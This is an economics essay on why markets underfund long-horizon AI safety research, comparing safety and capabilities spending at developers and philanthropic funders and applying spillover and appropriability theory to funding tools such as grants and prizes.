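# Why markets underfund long-horizon AI safety research, and which ways of financing it work

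## What long-horizon safety research is, and the economics needed to discuss it

AI safety research aims to make artificial intelligence systems behave as their makers intend and to prevent them from causing serious harm. Capabilities research aims to make the same systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, do both, though in very unequal amounts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6% of research computing power at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in one week of July 2026.

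Economists have standard explanations for why firms spend too little on research whose benefits come late or go mostly to other people. Some safety research fits that description closely, but some hardly fits it because it pays for itself within months.

### Product safety work and long-horizon work

Product safety work makes a developer's current model safer to sell, for example by stopping a chatbot from insulting customers. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they liked. In a variant, a second AI model does much of the rating by checking each answer against a written list of principles. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) judged both methods reasonably effective at keeping chatbots from answering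 offensively, which spares the developer embarrassing incidents.

Protecting a model against misuse is also product work. Developers run classifiers, which are separate models that screen conversations for misuse such as requests for help with biological weapons, and they pay outsiders to look for ways to get past the classifiers. In October 2026 Anthropic finished an automated system that does this testing in-house, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

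Long-horizon safety research is mainly useful for later, more capable systems. Much of it concerns scalable oversight, the problem of checking a system that is more capable than whoever is checking it. RLHF works only while a human rater can tell a good answer from a bad one. When the answer is a long proof or a large program that no rater can follow, the ratings no longer provide the information that training needs.

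Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as one remedy in 2018. Two AI systems defend opposing answers before a human judge. Each can attack the weakest step in the other's case, so the judge can concentrate on the step still in dispute instead of following the whole argument. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the theory for a judge who can do only a polynomial amount of work, which grows moderately with the size of the question. If both sides play optimally, debate leads the judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Theorists believe this class is far larger than the class of problems the judge could solve alone.

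"Optimal play" is a strong assumption, and later work has partly relaxed it. A 2024 result showed that the debater's effort can stay polynomial too, and a 2025 version called prover-estimator debate came with conditions under which a long chain of nested arguments remains sound. In 2024 experiments where weak language models judged strong ones, oversight worked in some settings but failed when the gap in ability grew too large. Delaney and colleagues considered debate too undeveloped to help the products of 2024. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) still found no documented case of a leading developer using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

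A more empirical line of research measures how quickly oversight deteriorates as the overseen system improves. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) studies how the overseer's success changes with the general ability of the models involved, across many protocols. It also examines a nested arrangement, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees one stronger still. If the relation held for models that do not yet exist, a developer could use it to estimate how large a gap in ability between overseer and overseen model is too large, but no developer needs that estimate to release a chatbot this year.

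Other researchers work on formal verification, which aims to prove mathematically how a system will behave. *Expert Survey* (2025) lists it under theoretical foundations, alongside decision theory (the formal study of rational choice) and control theory (the engineering of stable systems).

The two sorts of work differ commercially in the three incentives that Delaney and colleagues considered: a developer's reputation, regulators' demands, and whether the research makes the product more useful. An insulting chatbot loses its developer customers this quarter, while a missing theorem about debate has no such immediate effect. The researchers reviewed published papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and identified three areas with few or no papers and little prospect of stronger incentives: safety by design (which includes formal proofs), the risks of AI systems interacting with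 one another, and deliberately building small misbehaving models to study. Their count stops in July 2024 and misses unpublished work, and their reading of incentives is a matter of judgement. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, a philanthropic funder's programme page, makes the same diagnosis of "foundational, pre-product safety science", though a funder that exists to fill such gaps has some reason to see them.

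"Long-horizon" describes when research becomes useful, so a project can stop being long-horizon as models improve. Most research on overseeing superhuman systems has been theoretical, but *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, Schmidt Sciences' 2026 funding agenda, argues that models are now capable enough for useful experiments. Its research questions include which properties of a stronger model a weaker overseer can reliably verify, and what evidence would justify trusting a safety test outside the settings where researchers tried it. The answers would be commercially valuable fairly soon to a developer whose next model is too capable for its human checkers to evaluate.

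### Work that is hard to classify

Researchers developed RLHF as a safety technique for AI systems that did not yet exist, but it also made models more likely to give helpful answers, which made them easier to sell. There is no good way to decide whether a dollar spent on RLHF today is spent on safety or capabilities, and Delaney and colleagues concede that there is "no clear boundary" between the two. Sorting the spending by team does not solve the problem either. According to *Alignment*, the web page of Anthropic's alignment team, the same group studies the risks of future models and designs the personality of the current assistant.

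Labels are an even worse guide. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes how capabilities work can pass for safety work because a well-known safety team released it, a company wanted to look responsible, or the researchers were applying to a grantmaker that funds safety research. It proposes reporting how closely a safety score tracks a model's general ability. If the two rise together, ordinary capabilities research would probably have raised the safety score anyway. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) had suggested judging safety work by whether it improves safety relative to capabilities. Some anomaly detection methods meet this standard because they improve a model's ability to spot unusual inputs without making it substantially more accurate in general.

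People who want to limit the computing power that goes into capabilities need a rule that an auditor can apply. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count any computing that improves capabilities at all as capabilities, even if it also helps safety, and put misuse classifiers in a separate category. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to err towards classifying work as capabilities, and consider the boundaries too fuzzy for an exact classification. That preference makes sense for a cap, since a company under one would relabel whatever work it could as safety. It also means that RLHF counts as capabilities, whereas a definition by purpose would have counted the original RLHF research as safety. A developer with a lot of mixed work could honestly report two quite different safety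 shares, depending on the definition.

### The economic terms

The private return on a research project is what it earns for whoever pays for it. The social return is what it is worth to everyone, including the payer. Firms choose projects based on the private return, so they tend to underfund research when its private return is far below its social return.

Appropriability is the share of a project's value that its funder can keep. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms. The supplier may invest too little in safety because its price does not capture the full surplus that its safety work creates downstream. The argument that low appropriability reduces research spending goes back to the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1962.

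A spillover is the value that research provides to people who did not fund it. For example, once a developer publishes a working method of oversight, its rivals can use it immediately.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Spillovers are beneficial externalities. For a harmful one, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, harming victims who may never have dealt with the developer.

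A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, contrast a stable climate, which meets both conditions, with ocean fish, which run out, and satellite networks, whose owners can refuse access. Published safety research meets both conditions, so each developer has a reason to wait for another to pay for it, which economists call free-riding. A result that a developer keeps secret fails the second condition. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) applies the same reasoning to benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI systems can do, because any group can use a public benchmark but somebody has to pay to build it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that exploratory safety research has large upfront costs and benefits that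 spill over to others. It infers from these features, rather than from a measured shortfall, that markets probably undersupply such research.

Discounting converts future money into its value today. For example, $100 due in ten years is worth about $74 now at a discount rate of 3% a year, and about $25 at 15%.

Push funding, such as a grant, pays for research effort before anyone knows the result, while pull funding, such as a prize, pays only when somebody delivers the result.

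### A worked example

Take a research project that costs $10 million today. It has a 30% chance of producing something worth $200 million to society in ten years, and otherwise it produces nothing. The expected value today, to whoever is deciding, is

share kept × 0.30 × $200 million ÷ (1 + discount rate)^10.

Society keeps all of the project's value. At a discount rate of 3%, the project is worth about $44.6 million, more than four times its cost, so society should fund it. To a firm that can keep 20% of the value and discounts at 15%, the project is worth about $3 million, which is less than it costs, so the firm makes no mistake by declining.

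The firm differs from society in two respects, and changing them one at a time shows which of them does the damage.

| Share of value kept | Discount rate 3% | Discount rate 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $44.6 million | $14.8 million |
| 20% | $8.9 million | $3.0 million |

Low appropriability is enough on its own to make the project unprofitable. A firm as patient as society that could keep only a fifth of the value would get $8.9 million for the $10 million it spends. The high discount rate alone would still leave a profit, since an impatient firm that kept all the value would get $14.8 million. But impatience raises the share a firm must keep to break even from about 22% to about 67%.

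These results depend on the assumed numbers, especially the ten-year wait. If the payoff came after five years, the patient firm with a 20% share would narrowly go ahead, because that share would be worth $10.4 million today. Only low appropriability and the high discount rate together would stop the project, by reducing that value to $6.0 million. If the wait were longer than about thirteen years, a 15% discount rate would stop it even without low appropriability. The example therefore doesn't establish that appropriability is the main obstacle to safety research in general. That depends on how much of the value a developer keeps, how long the wait is, and how heavily investors discount future returns, all of which someone could try to estimate.

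The same arithmetic gives a first estimate of a remedy's cost. A grant of slightly more than $7 million would make the project worthwhile for the impatient firm. A prize payable on success in year ten would have to be about $95 million, because the firm applies its 30% chance of success and 15% discount rate to the prize as well. For a funder who discounts at 3%, the expected cost of that prize is about $21 million today, three times the grant. But with the prize, the funder pays nothing if the project fails and does not have to judge beforehand whether this firm is the right one to back.

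The remaining questions are which of these arguments explain why developers and investors spend so much more on capabilities than on safety, and which tools, from grants and prizes to rules that make developers pay, would close the gap.

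## What is spent on safety and on capabilities

Developers pay for safety research out of the same budgets as capabilities research, while philanthropists and governments pay for it separately. They report it in different units: Anthropic reports a share of its computing power, and philanthropists report the dollars they have promised. Neither unit measures research directly, and the gap between safety and capabilities spending depends a good deal on how one counts.

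### Safety's share inside the developers

Anthropic's figure of about 6% covers the week from 13 to 20 July 2026. The company published it that September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The figure is a share of the computing power used for AI research and development, which excludes computing power used to serve customers. Anthropic tracks computing power partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

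Anthropic's estimate uses a strict definition of safety work. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, it excludes any work that improves both safety and capabilities. It also excludes Anthropic's misuse classifiers, which run on a different part of the company's computing power. Anthropic calls the estimate conservative for both reasons. When the company counted only the AI research that AI carries out, safety's share was about 12%. The most likely explanation for the difference is that this second measure omits large training runs, which use a lot of computing power and little research labour.

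Training runs also make safety's share of research computing in a single week an uncertain guide to its share for the year. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated that the final runs behind released models took about 10% of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. If a developer fitted the same proportion of its year's research computing into ten weeks of final runs, those runs would use about half of its research computing power in those weeks. Safety's share could halve for the ten weeks but fall by only a tenth for the year. A week between large runs would overstate safety's share for the year.

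Computing power is also a poor measure of effort. Safety research usually needs less of it than frontier training does, as Anthropic itself pointed out, and a theorist working on debate may need almost none. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45,

where labour includes work done by AI. In this model an extra 1% of labour speeds progress slightly more than an extra 1% of computing power, yet a compute share leaves labour out altogether. If safety research relies more on people than capabilities research does, then 6% understates safety's part of the whole research budget. But the 6% covers all safety research that passed the strict test, including work on the next release, so the long-horizon part can only be smaller.

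*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August on monitoring that OpenAI introduced around the time it paused some frontier training. OpenAI's 20% figure measures compute used to operate models safely. This is in the same category as Anthropic's classifiers, which the 6% excludes, so the figure doesn't show that OpenAI does three times as much safety research.

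Publications allow a rough comparison across three developers. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. A language model used each title to estimate how likely the work was to concern safety, capabilities or something else. Curves fitted to each company's safety share over time show Anthropic's falling markedly, OpenAI's rising, and Google DeepMind's rising slightly. The author thought a newcomer looking only at recent output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally.

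That is weak evidence about spending. The author concedes that a post on a company's front page and a paper in an index represent different amounts of work. Anthropic's decline may only mean that the people who build products such as Claude Code have become more vocal. Counting titles also ignores cost, so a short theoretical paper counts for as much as an experiment on thousands of chips. Safety's share of publications is probably also larger than its share of spending, because developers have a commercial reason to keep capabilities results secret and to publicise safety results.

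### How far the definition moves the ratio

Dean and Larsen's proposal for compute disclosures includes an invented example of a developer that happens to resemble Anthropic. The developer uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research, 4% for research with minimal benefit to capabilities, and 4% for misuse classifiers. Customers and idle chips account for the remaining 28%. If all the research with minimal benefit to capabilities is safety research, safety gets 4/68, or 5.9%, of the computing power used for research. The example can therefore stand in for the breakdown that Anthropic's single percentage does not provide.

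| What counts as safety | Safety's share of total computing | Capabilities computing per unit of safety computing |
|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon research only, assuming it is half of the 4% | 2% | 32 |
| All research with minimal benefit to capabilities | 4% | 16 |
| The same, plus misuse classifiers | 8% | 8 |
| The same, plus a tenth of capabilities research, as work that serves both ends | 14.4% | 4 |

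The half in the first row and the tenth in the last are illustrative assumptions. Even without the first row, the ratio falls from 16 to 4, though the imaginary company's activities are the same in every row. A developer that wanted to look responsible would choose the last row, and a critic would choose the first. The narrower rows are more relevant to long-horizon research because the others add mostly product work.

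Even better auditing may be too imprecise to measure the share of computing that goes to safety research. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every job, classify the jobs, publish the totals and let an outside auditor check them. They think thorough auditing could hold the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing, the possible error is larger than the 4% that goes to safety research. The audit could establish that capabilities research takes roughly two thirds of the total, but not whether safety research takes 2% or 8%.

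Westover and Sheffield's rules are meant to limit capabilities research, so they sensibly treat activities that use little computing power as negligible. A measure of safety effort that used the same rule would exclude much of the theoretical work on scalable oversight.

### Money from outside the developers

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

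Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by a platform that makes grants itself, gives estimates for twelve other funders. Grouping them by type produces these totals:

| Type of funder | 2024 | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $168 million | $351 million | over $1,000 million |
| A developer's foundation (OpenAI Foundation) | no figure | $0 | $250 million |
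| Donor advisers and multi-donor funds (Longview Philanthropy, Astralis Foundation, Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Transformative AI Fund) | at least $46 million | at least $111 million | $453 million |
| Other foundations (Macroscopic, Schmidt Sciences, GTR AI Safety Fund) | no figure | at least $40 million | $130 million |
| Makers of small grants (BlueDot Impact, Manifund) | no figure | $6 million | $19 million |
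| Total | at least $214 million | at least $508 million | about $1,850 million |

The 2024 column is incomplete. Its third row includes only the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the predecessor of the Transformative AI Fund, and omits Longview's giving that year, which was probably below $30 million. Some of the apparent ninefold growth in two years therefore comes from better coverage. Coefficient Giving's own figures, which don't have this problem, grew about sixfold.

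The amounts for 2026 are forecasts, and some are more reliable than others. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", a programme that also covers biological and cyber defence and AI's effects on young people. By 1 November it had not published a list of the grants. The $200 million for Longview was a target on a hiring page that Longview has since removed, and Macroscopic's "up to $100 million" covers all its focus areas, including animal welfare. If these three gave AI safety half of what the table assumes, the total would still be nearly $1.6 billion.

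Counting multi-year grants as if grantees spent them at once causes a bigger distortion. Coefficient Giving's recent grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the AI industry. If Coefficient Giving paid every commitment in two equal yearly instalments, grantees would receive about $675 million in 2026, a third less than the headline figure. A good part of this money pays for training programmes, security or policy work, so the total for safety research itself is smaller, but the funders' figures don't show by how much.

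Some dollars also appear twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient Giving awarded BlueDot Impact $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot makes grants of its own. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave about $2.8 million through Manifund's platform in the first ten months of 2026. Removing that sum and all of BlueDot's grants lowers the 2026 total by less than 1%, consistent with Manifund's view that such overlaps make little difference. Longview could cause more double counting because it moves most of its money by advising wealthy donors on which grants to make. If those donors paid through another fund in the table, both rows would include the grant.

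Lists can also give different totals for the same funder. Manifund puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 total at $409 million because it counts all of two funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks more broadly. The table uses Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million.

The table omits government budgets and direct support from companies. Nvidia, for example, has promised British researchers computing power that it values at $250 million over five years, for work on the safety and security of AI agents. Government programmes would need to be added with care because some include private money. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a pooled fund of over £27 million whose backers include Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Anthropic and OpenAI.

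### The capabilities side

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, by Denain and Wu's estimate. This includes experiments, generating synthetic training data, basic research, unreleased models and any computing that OpenAI's safety researchers used, but not salaries. Denain and Wu found much smaller sums in the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, $141 million at MiniMax and $216 million at Z.ai, each over twelve months. The known philanthropic money for AI safety in 2024 would therefore have paid for the research computing of one second-tier developer.

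Most newer figures combine spending on research with the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on computing in 2025, and testimony by its president, Greg Brockman, that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic reportedly spent just over 40% as much as OpenAI in 2025, or about $6.5 billion.

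Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026 (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). The following month it amended the filing to add third-quarter results, which showed that revenue had risen to $17 billion but growth had slowed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It had an operating loss of $567 million and spent $5 billion on short-term computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The loss implies operating costs of about $17.6 billion for the three months. Research accounts for at most that much, since the total also includes the costs of serving customers, sales and administration. The short-term computing alone cost more than twice what all the philanthropists in the table expect to commit in the year. The amended filing also lists $895.4 billion of computing commitments,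 but like Coefficient Giving's multi-year grants, these don't measure one year's spending.

Epoch AI noted reports that Anthropic's computing bill would reach about $6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If between a third and two thirds of that went to research, the 6% share for safety was worth roughly $120 million to $240 million a quarter, not counting salaries. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder, commits an average of about $250 million a quarter to the entire field, so Anthropic's internal safety research alone may cost nearly as much.

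### Why the older ratios are out of date

OpenAI's research computing alone cost 23 times the $214 million that the table shows for safety spending in 2024. Estimates that put safety spending at about $100 million give a ratio of 50 to one, but Coefficient Giving by itself committed $168 million that year.

Both numbers exclude safety research done by AI developers themselves. If OpenAI had devoted 6% of its research computing to safety in 2024, the share Anthropic devoted in the one week measured in 2026, it would have spent $300 million, more than all the known philanthropic funding. Counting that money as safety spending instead of capabilities spending would reduce the ratio to about 9 to 1.

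Spending on both safety and capabilities has since grown enormously. If half of the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026 goes to research, the ratio of that research spending to outside safety funding is about 14 to one. It falls to 7 to one if 6% of the research computing goes to safety. The decline in the ratio since 2024 is not reliable, because it depends on the assumed half and on better coverage of small funders. But the comparison shows that a ratio calculated from 2024 figures could be wrong by a factor of several, even apart from disagreements about definitions.

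These ratios compare the whole outside field with a single developer. Including Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI would add tens of billions of dollars to capabilities spending but nothing to philanthropic funding, so the ratio to outside money would be much higher. But if every developer spent 6% on safety, the ratio that includes internal safety work could not exceed about 16 to one, however many developers were included. If the others spent only 2%, the limit would be 49 to one. The safety share at developers other than Anthropic therefore affects the industry-wide ratio more than any correction to the philanthropic total would.

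### A gap is not yet underfunding

These ratios don't prove that safety research gets too little money. Capabilities experiments can need thousands of chips, while a useful theorem about oversight may need two mathematicians and a year. Sensible spending would make the last dollar achieve as much in one kind of research as in the other, which need not make the totals equal. Safety research could have all the money it can use well at 16 to one, or be badly short of money even at one to one if the harm it might prevent were large enough.

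Comparing safety research only with capabilities research also leaves out a third large use of computing power, which is serving customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing among all three. In one version, the probability of catastrophe is 75% if development goes ahead at full speed. Moving computing from customers to safety research early on lowers it to 51%, within one percentage point of the probability under the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research. These percentages depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured well. But the result undermines the idea that every dollar for safety must come out of capabilities research.

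Showing that safety research is underfunded requires finding projects that are worth more than they cost but that nobody pays for. Spending totals can't identify these projects because they include only funded ones.

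## Research whose benefits others can use for free

In 1959 Richard Nelson argued in "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" that worthwhile basic research can go unfunded because its results are useful to many firms besides the one that pays. Kenneth Arrow extended the argument to invention in general three years later. It depends on knowledge being hard to sell or keep to oneself, so it should apply to safety research. But capabilities research also produces knowledge, and investors fund it on an enormous scale.

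### Why knowledge is hard to sell

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) starts from the fact that research produces information, which costs almost nothing to pass on. Once a result exists, everyone who could use it should get it free, because any price turns away some users without saving any resources. But a result that everyone gets free earns nothing for whoever paid for the research.

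A patent or a trade secret lets the owner charge for a result but keeps it from some people who could use it. For safety research, that exclusion could be serious, since a developer that profits from keeping an oversight method to itself leaves its rivals' models less safe. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, opposed patents on basic science for a related reason. Technologies advance when many people try competing approaches, and the holder of a patent on an early scientific finding can shut the others out.

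Information is also hard to sell. Without legal protection, the first buyer can copy a result and resell it. Buyers can't tell what a result is worth until they have seen it, and by then they already have it. Arrow suggested that buyers might base their offers on the average value of similar information in the past, in which case they would offer too little for an exceptional result.

Patents solve only part of the problem. Arrow imagined an inventor who discovers, after elaborate tests, that a certain metal resists high heat. To receive the full value of the discovery, the inventor would have to be able to charge everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance, a second inventor who is led by the discovery to test chemically related metals, and everyone who benefits from the second inventor's discoveries. Real patent law covers far less. A firm also reveals some of its knowledge whenever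 it uses that knowledge in a product, and employees take more of it with them when they change jobs.

These problems are worst for basic research, which is useful only as an input to other research. Later researchers can hardly guess its value in advance, and the firm that paid for it can hardly charge them. Arrow thought it would have commercial value mainly if the firm could keep others from using it, which would slow down all the research that might have built on it. He concluded that private firms underinvest in research, and that the shortfall is larger the more basic the research is. (He gave risk as a separate reason, which would hold even if nothing leaked.)

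Much long-horizon safety research is basic research in Arrow's sense, meaning that its results are used as inputs to further inventive work. For example, a proof about debate is an input to oversight methods that somebody would still have to build, test and fit to a particular model.

Arrow also found that even perfect patents would leave a bias against major inventions. Suppose that a competitive industry makes a product for $60 a unit and that, at a price of p dollars, customers buy 100 − p units. An inventor who lowers the cost to $50 can charge a royalty of at most $10 a unit, because firms could otherwise keep the old method. The price stays at $60, the industry sells 40 units, and the inventor collects the entire gain of $400. An inventor who lowers the cost to $10 earns the most by charging a royalty of $45 a unit. The price falls to $55, the inventor collects $2,025, and customers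 gain $212.50 that the inventor cannot collect. The second inventor keeps about nine tenths of the total gain. The lost tenth is small compared with what most innovators appear to lose to imitation.

Nelson used similar reasoning in 1959 to argue that the existence of private basic research is a sign that there is too little of it. A profit-seeking laboratory expands its basic research until the last project only just breaks even. If that project also benefits outsiders, society would gain from more projects like it, provided that universities or public laboratories can do them as cheaply. Nelson conceded that the argument was not conclusive, because basic research projects differ from one another. It is also harder to apply to AI developers, because some may fund safety research out of conviction. Their last project may lose money, and whether society would gain from another one depends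 on how large the benefits to outsiders are.

### How much innovators keep

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in American business had kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Almost all the rest went to customers through lower prices. In his estimate, innovators started with about 7% of the gain, and competition then eroded their profits by about 20% a year. If an innovation's benefit to society continues undiminished, the share kept over its lifetime is

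7% × discount rate ÷ (discount rate + 20%).

The innovator's share of the benefits is 2.2% at a discount rate of 9% but only 0.9% at a rate of 3%, because a lower rate gives more weight to the later years, when the innovator's profits are gone.

Nordhaus measured innovation by productivity growth, which also includes gains from public research and better management. Private innovators did not pay for much of that growth, so the share of gains that firms keep from research they fund is probably higher than his figure. His figure is also an average over half a century of innovations, whereas a firm choosing its next project cares only about that project.

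*Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) directly estimates the return on additional research. The estimate has to account for two opposite effects that one firm's research has on other firms. Firms with similar technology learn from it, but competitors lose customers to the better product that results. Taking those customers benefits the firm that did the research but not society, so if this effect were large enough, firms could be doing too much research rather than too little.

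To separate the two effects, they measured how close each pair of firms was in technology, from the kinds of patents they held, and separately how close they were in the market, from the industries they sold to. For firms A and B, closeness in technology is

Σ(a × b) ÷ (√Σa² × √Σb²),

where a and b are the shares of each firm's patents in a given technology class, and the sums run over all classes. Two firms with the same mix of patents score 1, and two with no class in common score 0. If A's patents are split evenly between two classes and all of B's are in the first, the score is 0.5 ÷ 0.707, or about 0.71. Every $1 billion of B's accumulated research then adds $710 million to the pool of knowledge from which A can learn. The same formula, with shares of sales in place of patents, gives the pool of research that threatens A's business. Because some firms share a technology but have different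 customers, the researchers could estimate the effect of each pool separately. They used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which alter research spending for reasons unrelated to scientific opportunity, to check that the research was causing the effects.

Knowledge spillovers were the larger effect, and social returns were at least twice private returns. *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) extended the data to 2015 and covered 1,985 American firms. It estimated a social return of 57.7% on additional research and a private return of 13.6%. The firm that paid for the research therefore received about 24% of the social return, close to the 22% that the patient firm in the worked example needed to break even.

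These numbers are uncertain. When a technology becomes promising, every firm in the field does more research and every firm's value rises, which can be mistaken for a spillover. When Lucking and colleagues relied only on the tax changes, the apparent effect of other firms' research on a firm's market value fell by two thirds, though the effect on productivity held up. An alternative measure that allowed for learning between different technology classes raised the estimated effects on market value by about 60%. The data also cover only publicly traded firms with patents, while AI developers keep much of their knowledge secret.

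A more basic objection is that the method treats all knowledge that passes between firms as free, when some of it is licensed. Arqué-Castells and Spulber (2022), in *Measuring the Private and Social Returns to R&D*, collected data on technology deals between listed American firms and found a smaller gap between social and private returns once they took the deals into account. The University of Groningen's summary of the work, published under the same title (2022), puts the gains from this trade at about 10% of the firms' revenue. The correction matters most in industries where firms regularly license technology. Oversight research has no comparable market, so the older estimates, which show a wider gap, may be the better guide to it.

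### Capabilities research leaks too

Competitors can get a developer's capabilities research in all the ways Arrow described. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Both companies are in California, where courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that stop people from working for a competitor.

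A developer can partly escape Arrow's paradox by selling access to a model, because customers can try it without receiving its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. But selling access still leaks knowledge, because a rival can collect the model's answers and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Even at an assumed price of $1 per exchange, the three would have paid about $16 million in total, roughly a ninth of what MiniMax alone spent on research computing in twelve months.

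OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot that September, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). Both accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and a count of exchanges doesn't show how much ability the copies gained. But other evidence suggests the practice is widespread. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open models, according to Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026).

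Developers still spend billions of dollars on capabilities research, because they can earn a great deal before a result leaks. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or about $5.7 billion a month. If a new training method raised that by 1% and every rival copied the method after three months, Anthropic would still have collected about $170 million in extra revenue, less the cost of serving the additional customers. A theorem about debate that left revenue unchanged would earn nothing, however long it stayed secret.

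Leakage may even encourage research. Lucking and colleagues found that when firms working on similar technologies increased their research by 10%, a firm's own research relative to its sales was 12.5% higher, possibly because a firm needs its own active researchers to use what others discover.

If leakage alone doesn't deter investment, safety research must either leak more than capabilities research or earn developers less from what they keep. Developers' publishing choices suggest that it does both. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described its safety testing at length but withheld the model's size, design, training data and training methods, citing competition as well as safety. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally did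 not publish capabilities research, though the reason it gave was to avoid speeding up AI progress rather than to protect profit.

Developers chose these policies, which make it easier for others to use their safety research for free. A company readily publishes a result when keeping it secret would earn little, or when publication brings in recruits and goodwill. It may also want its rivals to use the result, since an accident at one developer could hurt them all. In each case, the company publishes because secrecy has little commercial value, so better protection for intellectual property would do little to increase spending on long-horizon safety research.

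Arrow's paradox does affect safety research more in one respect. A developer can rent out a model or a misuse classifier while keeping its contents hidden. A new way of overseeing models in training is harder to rent out, because buyers must learn how it works to apply it to their own models. When safety and capabilities are hard to separate, developers also have a reason to keep safety results secret. Blomquist and colleagues point out that sharing a safety advance can mean sharing capabilities with it, so a developer may withhold the safety results to protect its capabilities.

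### Safety work that pays

Safety research can attract private money even when others can use almost all of its benefits for free, as training from human feedback shows. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, published the method in 2017 as a way to teach AI systems goals that are easy to recognise but hard to write down. In one demonstration, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements of which of two short clips looked better.

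OpenAI later applied the method to language models and published the results in 2022. Human raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Using the method on the full-sized model took less than 2% of the computing needed to train GPT-3, though people also had to write and rate answers. Rivals could read how OpenAI had done it, and they adopted the technique. The work was still worth the money to OpenAI, because its gain from a much more useful product was so large compared with the cost.

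In the theory of public goods, a privileged group is one in which some member gains enough from a public good to provide it even if nobody else contributes. Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to powerful states, but it also fits a developer with a large market. It will pay for safety research when the gain to its own products exceeds the cost, even if its competitors learn from the research too.

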